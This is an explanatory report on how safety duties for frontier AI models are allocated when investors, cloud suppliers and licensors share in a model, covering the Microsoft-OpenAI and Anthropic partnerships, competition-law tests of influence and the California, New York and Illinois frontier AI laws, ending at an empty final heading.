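# Who is legally responsible for the safety of an AI model that several companies helped to build

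## How do several companies come to share one frontier model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Building one takes billions of dollars and tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies have both. The company whose name is on a model has therefore often trained it on a second company's chips with a third company's money. Sometimes it started from a model another company had already built.

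Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to impose safety duties for these models, meaning legal obligations to assess, reduce, report or answer for a model's risks. American statutes mostly place these duties on a "developer", and the EU's AI Act places them on a "provider". Where such laws also take account of a company's partners, they tend to do so through ownership or formal control, but a partner can have considerable practical power over a model without either. How much this matters depends on what the partners share and which decisions each can make.

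### Training, weights and release

A language model processes text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. These numbers start out random, so the model produces gibberish at first. During training, a computer feeds the model huge quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better.

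Developers usually train a model in two stages. Apple, describing its newest models in June 2026, said it first pre-trained on broad data, which gave all its models a common foundation. It then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on narrower material. Its engineers showed the models worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Much of the safety work happens during fine-tuning, when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can fine-tune the model again can weaken this safety training, deliberately or by accident.

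The weights are the finished product, a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run or retrain the model. A company can release a model to outsiders by keeping the weights on servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it later, but once it publishes them, it can't do either for the copies that other people run.

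Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 2×10^26 FLOP. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about two months. Several laws use training compute as a threshold because it is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

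### The types of deal

The simplest tie between companies that share a model is investment. An investor can buy shares or lend through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon used convertible notes to invest $8.0 billion in Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, between 2023 and 2025, and that the notes are now converting into nonvoting preferred stock.

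Most labs also rent the computing capacity they train on. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' securities filings and finds that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, supplies Anthropic with computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Suppliers often provide finance too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract, filed for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the chip company Broadcom commits to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. This makes Broadcom a large creditor of Anthropic as well as a supplier.

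Under a technology licence, one company lets another build on its models or methods. Apple and Google call their arrangement a collaboration, but it closely resembles a licence. In January, Google (2026) published a joint statement announcing that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Five months later, Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Neither announcement specifies whether Apple began from Gemini's weights or trained new ones with Google's methods. Customers would not see the difference, but it could decide a legal case that depends on which company trained the model.

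In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the start-up. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay the model-building start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its software, offered jobs to 109 of its staff and invested $1 billion in the remaining company (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Deals with the same legal form can affect start-ups very differently. Poolside's three founders are staying, but in Nvidia's earlier deal with the chip start-up Groq, the top engineers left and Groq appointed new leadership.

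Pure cases of training under contract, in which one company simply trains a model to another's order, are harder to find. The nearest recent case is Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In April 2026 Cursor announced that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train its models in SpaceX's Colossus data centre. In return, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or else pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By July the two, still separate companies, were planning to launch their first jointly developed model, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX completed the purchase in August (Cursor, 2026).

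Cursor is also an example of the last type, in which a company modifies a model that someone else has built and may have no dealings with the builder beyond accepting a licence. Its Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot had published. Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, which would mean that Cursor's modification took roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot's original training.

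### Who can decide, and who can only refuse

A model's safety depends on a few decisions about starting a training run, testing, holding the weights, releasing the model, monitoring its use, and shutting it down. The lab's managers normally make all of them, but who else can make or block them depends on the deal.

A training run needs chips and money, so a supplier of either can often stop one by withholding it. Before April, Cursor had the staff and plans for larger models but could not train them without someone else's data centre. An investor who pays in instalments has similar power, because it can withhold a payment if its conditions aren't met. Rijo found that the terms on which Anthropic's suppliers lend to it and buy its shares depend on chip deliveries and revenue. Such conditions reward a lab for growing but don't require it to make a safer model.

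Whoever runs the tests chooses which dangers to look for and how bad a result has to be before anyone acts on it. Google helped to build Apple's models, but Apple used its own graders to assess them, and native speakers helped refine its red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful output). A licensor, a large customer or a cloud company could require tests in a contract and refuse to proceed without them. A company that modifies a model has to make a new decision about testing, because the existing results are from tests of the earlier version.

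Several partners may hold a model's weights at once. A lab that rents servers stores its weights on another company's machines. The lab decides who may log in, and the cloud company secures the building and much of the hardware. If the lab licenses the weights themselves, the licensee has its own copy and can retrain it within the contract's limits. Moonshot gave up all control over who can have a copy when it published the weights of its Kimi model.

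The company that puts its name on the product normally decides whether to release it, but a licensor may have reserved a right of approval, and investors with board seats may have a vote. Distributors can also influence the decision. Cloud marketplaces, the online shops through which cloud companies sell other firms' software, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If a marketplace declined to list a new model, Anthropic could still sell it directly, but could earn much less from the release.

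In these marketplaces, a cloud company that handles the customer's account may be better placed than the lab to notice misuse and cut the customer off, depending on what the contract lets each of them see. Some systems are designed so that no company can monitor much. Apple runs its server models on Private Cloud Compute, which it built so that nobody, including Apple, stores or receives users' data. For the most capable of these models, Apple has extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, where the same privacy guarantee applies.

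A supplier's greatest power appears to be the ability to shut a model down, but the evidence for this power is mixed. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a May 2026 post in which Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the press release about the deal contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

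The terms on file allow only a slower exit. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so neither can leave before about April. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, which suggests it could afford to leave. But one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. A threat to withdraw is less convincing when the supplier would lose a third of its income. Anthropic also buys capacity elsewhere, so losing one data centre would not shut Claude down.

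### Legal control and de facto influence

A company has legal control over a lab if it has a formal power to direct it, such as a majority of the votes or the right to appoint most of the board. It can then make any of the six decisions that belong to the lab, if necessary by replacing the people who disagree. A company has de facto influence if it lacks legal control but has practical power over one or more of the six decisions. That power can come from money, computing capacity, contract terms or staff.

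The companies that legally control a developer can be different from those that supply its capacity or money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a share structure in which even legal control is split. A trust of financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Another class of shares has no votes in the ordinary course and is held mainly by what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners". A test that counted only votes and board seats would leave out these shareholders, however much capacity or money they supplied.

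De facto influence, unlike legal control, can vary from one decision to another. A chip supplier may be able to prevent a training run but have no say over testing. Its power is mostly the ability to withhold chips. It cannot order the lab to run a better evaluation unless it makes the evaluation a condition of supply, and the lab can then look for another supplier. The supplier's influence will often depend more on how good the lab's alternatives are than on the wording of the contract.

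### The Lab, the Cloud Company and the Modifier

Because real contracts are long and partly secret, a simple invented case makes it easier to compare the laws. It has three companies.

The Lab trains a frontier model with 2×10^26 FLOP on the Cloud Company's chips. The Lab has annual revenue of $200 million and has spent $3 billion on AI development in three years, so it relies on outside capital.

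The Cloud Company has annual revenue of $100 billion. It owns a non-voting 40% stake in the Lab and has a board observer, who may attend directors' meetings but not vote. On these facts, it does not legally control the Lab, but it has the chips the Lab uses and a large financial interest in what the Lab does with them.

Later the Modifier uses 8×10^25 FLOP to retrain the model, which is 40% of the compute the Lab used. The retraining alone is less than 10^26 FLOP, but the retrained model's total, including the Lab's training, is 2.8×10^26 FLOP.

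## How much say do investors and cloud partners have over a lab's safety decisions?

In the invented case, the Cloud Company's relationship with the Lab is roughly like Microsoft's with OpenAI, or Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The public documents on these real partnerships cover money, chips and licences in detail but contain little about safety. Of the three investors, only Microsoft has described a formal role for itself in deciding whether a lab's model was safe to release. It had that role through a joint review board, which its shareholding would not have revealed.

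### Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and by 2023 it had committed about $13 billion. This gave it no vote on OpenAI's non-profit board, although it had a non-voting observer there from late 2023 until July 2024. Its power came from contracts that required OpenAI to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and let Microsoft build OpenAI's technology into its own products. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had approved OpenAI's plan to get extra data centres from other suppliers. It also replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer each new order to Microsoft first.

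In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27%, or 32.5% excluding recent funding rounds. Mohamed (2025) reported in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept legal control. Six months later Microsoft (2026) announced a revised agreement that further loosened the companies' ties.

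Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, before recent funding rounds | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | "Major shareholder", no figure |
| Computing capacity | Right of first refusal | Right ended; OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | Azure remains the primary cloud |
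| Sale of model access to other firms | Only through Azure | Only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Through 2030 | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

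Most of these terms determine how much each company earns. The closest to a release decision is a line in the 2025 statement that allows OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish these criteria, which might be meant to keep dangerous models off the internet or to stop OpenAI from giving away a product that Microsoft sells. OpenAI had already published the weights of two models in August 2025, so the earlier contract can't have banned this completely.

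Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, which would end part of Microsoft's licence. The new agreement protected Microsoft by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. It also let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI only within certain compute thresholds. After the April revision, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026), Microsoft no longer had to decide how to respond if OpenAI reached AGI.

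The same article suggests why Microsoft's hold on OpenAI had weakened. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. Microsoft considered suing both companies over its exclusivity rights, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Quartz (2026). It gave up those rights within weeks. Microsoft's contract was strong enough to support a threat to sue, but the threat concerned where OpenAI could sell its models, and no public account connects it to how OpenAI tested them.

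### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to a policy paper Microsoft wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Any model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on had to go through the board's review before its first release or deployment. Staff prepared the evidence using Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of earlier launches. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

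This formally gave Microsoft a say in testing and release, two of the six decisions that matter most for safety, but both companies seem to have bypassed the board. Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022, months before the public launch, without the board's approval. Nobody told OpenAI's directors. Microsoft at first disputed a *New York Times* report of the test, then confirmed it.

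Hagey describes two more episodes on OpenAI's side. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Later, Altman told a senior colleague that OpenAI's legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, but the company's top lawyer could not say where Altman had got that impression.

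The India test gives more reason to doubt that a cautious partner will restrain a hasty lab, because in this case Microsoft, the partner, acted hastily. A joint review works only if neither company can deploy a model without it, and Microsoft could deploy GPT-4 itself because it had access to the model and a search engine to put it in.

The 2023 paper did not explain how the board voted or what happened when the companies disagreed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could have vetoed an OpenAI release. Neither the 2025 statement nor the 2026 one mentions the board. However, a lawsuit over GPT-4o alleges that Microsoft approved that model through the board.

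### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's large investors have a great deal of money at stake but almost no votes. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the stakes that the November filing projected the two companies would own after Anthropic's stock market listing. The real figures are probably slightly lower, because Anthropic sold more shares than the filing assumed. When the listing closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had also sold about $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom.

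Class N shares carry the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy and become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Google's purchase agreement limits how much of Anthropic Google may own. If the full $10 billion purchase would have taken Google past the limit, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. A percentage stake can therefore understate an investor's financial exposure to a lab.

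The independent trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the co-founders' holding company choose the directors. The holding company votes through a single Class F share. Lichtenberg found that if most of the founders can't agree how to cast this vote, it follows the public shareholders' vote, and that it lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Amazon and Google elect no directors under this structure.

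Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), which the pseudonymous writer loops wrote shortly before the listing, reports that the Trust had elected both of them. So the one body with no money in the company chose the directors who oversee safety.

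How the Trust would use its power is harder to judge. It can block major company decisions as well as fill board seats, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. In October, its four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

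Amazon and Google have commercial leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes's report on the October filing. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

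But a quarrel that ended the contract would be expensive for Amazon too, because Anthropic has promised it about six times the $18 billion that Amazon had invested by June 2026. Anthropic has also spread its orders among suppliers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic computing commitments of $895.4 billion in early November, and the minimum promised to Amazon is about an eighth of that. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to hurry a model or hold one back, it could not outvote anyone, so it would have to bargain or rely on a right in a contract that the public can't see.

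### The Federal Trade Commission's look inside the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has seen those contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a year later.

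The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of revenue. They also got rights to be consulted, certain control rights and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, and in return they got discounted computing capacity. The partners also exchanged technology, employees and confidential information about models and finances.

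Consultation and access to information are the most relevant of these to safety. A cloud company that learns about a model before its release can object, even if it cannot stop the launch. But the staff were studying competition, and they did not ask who set the tests for dangerous capabilities or who could overrule a bad result. They worried that the partnerships might tie up chips and engineers, make it costly for a lab to change supplier, and give the cloud companies information that their rivals lacked.

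The published version also describes many rights in general terms, to protect commercial secrets, so readers often can't tell which investor held which right. The staff finished their report before OpenAI's restructuring and most of Anthropic's present financing, and the contracts have since changed. The report is good evidence that a minority investor can obtain some control by contract, but it can't show what Amazon or Google may do at Anthropic today.

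### How competition law grades influence

Competition authorities have long had to decide when a partnership amounts to a takeover, and they have developed tests for influence that a company can have without a majority of votes.

British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence over its policy, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the merger regulator, takes to include strategic direction and commercial goals. A stake with more than 25% of the votes is usually enough, because its holder can block special resolutions, which need a three-quarters majority. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It considers board seats, finance and supply agreements as well as votes.

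The next level above material influence is de facto control, where a company determines another's policy in practice without holding most of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest, which normally means holding more than half of the votes. A company that moves up a level creates a new merger for the CMA to review, even if it has been an investor for years.

The EU asks whether a company can exercise "decisive influence" over another. A minority investor can have such influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. The ordinary protections of a minority shareholder, such as a veto over changes to the company's statutes, are not enough. Long-term supply contracts and loans can contribute to decisive influence, usually alongside ties through shares or governance. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired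 lasting control of OpenAI.

Germany's merger law sets a lower bar. It covers acquisitions of 25% of a company's capital or votes, as well as any lesser tie that confers a "competitively significant influence". In November 2023 the Federal Cartel Office, the German competition authority, considered that Microsoft's investments had given it such influence over OpenAI. It did not review the partnership, because OpenAI did not have substantial business in Germany at the relevant time.

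The Cloud Company would fare differently under these tests. Its 40% stake in the Lab has no votes, so the usual British assumption about stakes above 25% would not apply. The CMA could still find material influence from the combination of the board observer, the money and the Lab's need for chips. The European Commission would probably find no decisive influence unless the contract gave the Cloud Company a veto over strategic decisions. In Germany, 40% of the capital would meet the test on its own, even without votes. Whether the authority could review the deal would also depend on other conditions, such as turnover.

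### What the CMA decided

The CMA began to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November the non-profit's board had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

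The CMA asked whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. It considered Microsoft's investment and technology rights, OpenAI's dependence on Azure, and Microsoft's part in Altman's return. The partnership kept changing during the inquiry. A January 2025 deal let OpenAI use other data centres, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA could not review the 2019 acquisition of influence either, because British law generally gives it only four months to act after a merger has been completed and made public. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, cautioned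 that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The finding is more useful than the outcome for deciding how to allocate safety duties. An authority with access to internal documents concluded that a company with no vote on the board could influence OpenAI's policy. A law that applied only to companies with majority ownership or the right to appoint directors would not have covered that company.

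The CMA's two decisions on Anthropic are less informative. In September 2024 it closed its inquiry into Amazon's investment without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too small for the merger rules to apply. That November it found that Google had not acquired material influence. Both decisions came before the financing and supply contracts of 2026, so neither is a reliable guide to how much influence Amazon or Google has now.

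### OpenAI's safety committee

Under pressure from regulators, OpenAI has since given a single body the power to stop a release. Its parent was a Delaware charity headquartered in California, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of both states not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. Both relied on commitments from OpenAI.

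The undertakings preserved a Safety and Security Committee at the non-profit Foundation. The committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require changes to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

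Authority over safety does not depend on the size of an owner's stake here. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, yet the Foundation appoints the directors and its committee can stop a launch. Under a law that assigned responsibility by size of stake, Microsoft would have been responsible rather than the Foundation.

One weakness of the committee is that it depends on the company's staff for information. Another is that most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the undertakings took effect. OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so its record is hard to assess.

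The undertakings also leave a gap. The committee's authority extends to OpenAI, but Microsoft's licence gives it separate rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft could deploy a model after the committee had stopped OpenAI from releasing it, which is a practical question after the test in India.

### From commercial influence to safety

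Material influence concerns a company's policy in general, and some decisions are both commercial and safety decisions. A launch date, for example, determines when a lab starts to earn money from a model and how long its staff have to test it. A partner that can bring the date forward can therefore reduce the time for testing, even if it has no view on safety.

Altman's return to OpenAI is the best evidence that an investor's influence can override a board's formal authority. The board had legal control and used it to remove Altman, whom it no longer trusted. According to Hagey, it did so partly because of what he had told directors about safety reviews. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff then made their threat to resign credible. It is uncertain how much Microsoft contributed to the outcome, since many employees were loyal to Altman and stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.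 The dispute was also about who should lead the company, not whether to release a particular model.

The rest of the evidence gives less support for treating commercial influence as influence over safety. Microsoft's published rights cover exclusivity, payment and the use of technology, and none entitles it to order a test. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, but this doesn't show whether they see its test results before listing a new Claude model in their marketplaces. Microsoft had a place in OpenAI's safety reviews because of a separate arrangement about deployment, which two companies could make without either investing in the other.

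A finding of material influence is a good reason to demand a partner's contracts and the minutes of any joint review, but it doesn't show who made a particular decision. The Cloud Company might have material influence over the Lab through its chips without ever having seen a test result. A small licensor with no shares could have stopped the model if its contract gave it the right to approve each release.

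## Whom do American frontier AI laws and bills call the developer?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three place their safety duties on whoever trained the model. No American frontier AI law makes a company responsible because it had influence over a lab. Ties between companies matter only when a developer works out whether it is large enough for the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has the same design with different thresholds.

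### Training and initiating

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The full definitions, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, also require that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model.

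The reference to intention matters during training. Halfway through, the Lab has used exactly 10^26 operations to train its model, which does not yet exceed the threshold. Without the reference to intention, the Lab could have claimed up to that point that it had no frontier model and therefore no duties.

"Initiated" might also cover a company that orders a model and has a contractor train it. If Google trained Apple's newest models on Apple's orders, Apple could have initiated the training. Both companies would then be frontier developers, provided the models were large enough. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the Cloud Company neither trained the model nor initiated its training, because it only rented chips to the Lab, and the Lab decided to start the run.

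New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a developer in full, so it covers a person who initiated the training of a frontier model as well as one who trained it. The law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also includes those who initiated training. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits them, paraphrasing the definition as a person who has trained a frontier model.

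Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the version the Senate passed should be the one that became law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties for large developers begin a year later, as DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

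The Illinois Senate's version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. It omits the words about intending to use enough computing power, and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A lab in the middle of its first large training run could therefore argue that the model it is training isn't a frontier model yet. The argument is weak, because "initiates" would then add almost nothing, but the wording in California and New York rules it out.

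New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, SpaceX and Cursor might have counted as a single developer of their joint model before SpaceX bought Cursor. Neither law specifies how a group's members should divide the duties, or whether one member can file a report for all of them. SB 53's definitions do not include "person".

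Under all three laws, a partner that only receives a copy of a model and offers it to customers does not become the model's developer. Microsoft would not have become GPT-4's developer by testing it in India. But a cloud company that has trained any frontier model of its own might have to publish a transparency report before deploying another lab's model. The duty to publish applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", which, read literally, includes a model trained by another lab, whereas the duty to report incidents concerns "its frontier models".

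### What changes at $500 million

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

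A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering tests for dangerous capabilities, the decision to release a model and the security of its weights. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. In all three states, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

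A developer's size also affects whether the state can fine it. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must still report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

With revenue of $200 million, the Lab is below the threshold on its own. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, which would have made the Lab a large developer with the heavier duties, whatever its relationship with the Cloud Company. The sponsor raised the threshold to $500 million as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

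### Affiliates and the meaning of control

The three states define an affiliate in the same words, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. If the Cloud Company is the Lab's affiliate, the Lab must add $100 billion to its own revenue, which puts it far above the threshold.

The extra duties would still fall on the Lab. The Cloud Company would not have to write a framework or report incidents, because an affiliate's only role in these definitions is to add revenue. Even a very broad definition of "affiliate" would therefore only add to a lab's duties, without making an influential partner responsible for the model.

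None of the three laws defines "control". Their wording closely resembles the definition of an affiliate in US securities regulations, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or otherwise. A court that borrowed this meaning could consider the Lab's supply contract as well as the Cloud Company's shares.

It would probably still find no control, because the Cloud Company's power to withhold chips doesn't let it direct the Lab's policies. If the contract required the Cloud Company's consent to each annual budget or new product, the answer would be much less certain.

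OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore the problem because each earns far more than $500 million by itself. It matters for a lab that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue. Such a lab has to judge for itself whether its main backer controls it, and if it wrongly decides that the backer does not, it could operate without a framework until a regulator objects.

The New York office that administers the Act could settle the matter fairly quickly, because it can issue rules to implement the Act. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it can't change them itself.

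Illinois uses a much broader test of company ties for auditors. A large frontier developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, with no exception for non-voting shares. The Cloud Company's stake would disqualify it from auditing the Lab, however little control it had. Legislators evidently accepted that money alone could compromise an auditor's judgement, but did not apply this reasoning to a lab's investors.

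### Ownership disclosure

New York comes closest to identifying a partner that lacks legal control. Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or has done so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is someone who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name.

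For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Illinois has the same thresholds but requires renewal every year. In both states, a developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The rule refers to an "interest" in the developer and does not mention votes, so the Cloud Company's 40% stake should count. But only large frontier developers have to file. Unless the Lab already qualifies as one, perhaps because the Cloud Company controls it, the state will not receive the filing that would disclose the stake.

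The higher threshold for public companies also leaves out most of the investors discussed so far. Now that Anthropic is listed, it would have to name only a holder of half the company. That excludes Amazon and Google, both of which it would have to name if it were still private. Securities rules require a listed company to identify holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, but they don't cover non-voting shares such as Anthropic's Class N. A company that only lends money or supplies chips has no ownership interest to disclose.

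New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more than a list of owners. A summary of the main supply contracts would be more useful for judging who has influence in practice.

The penalty provision in both states applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement on file. Neither law defines a large frontier model. A cloud company that runs a lab's model for customers could be said to operate it, but would have a good argument that the penalty was not meant for cloud companies. The provision refers to the filing that "this section" requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

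### Dean Ball's definition of control

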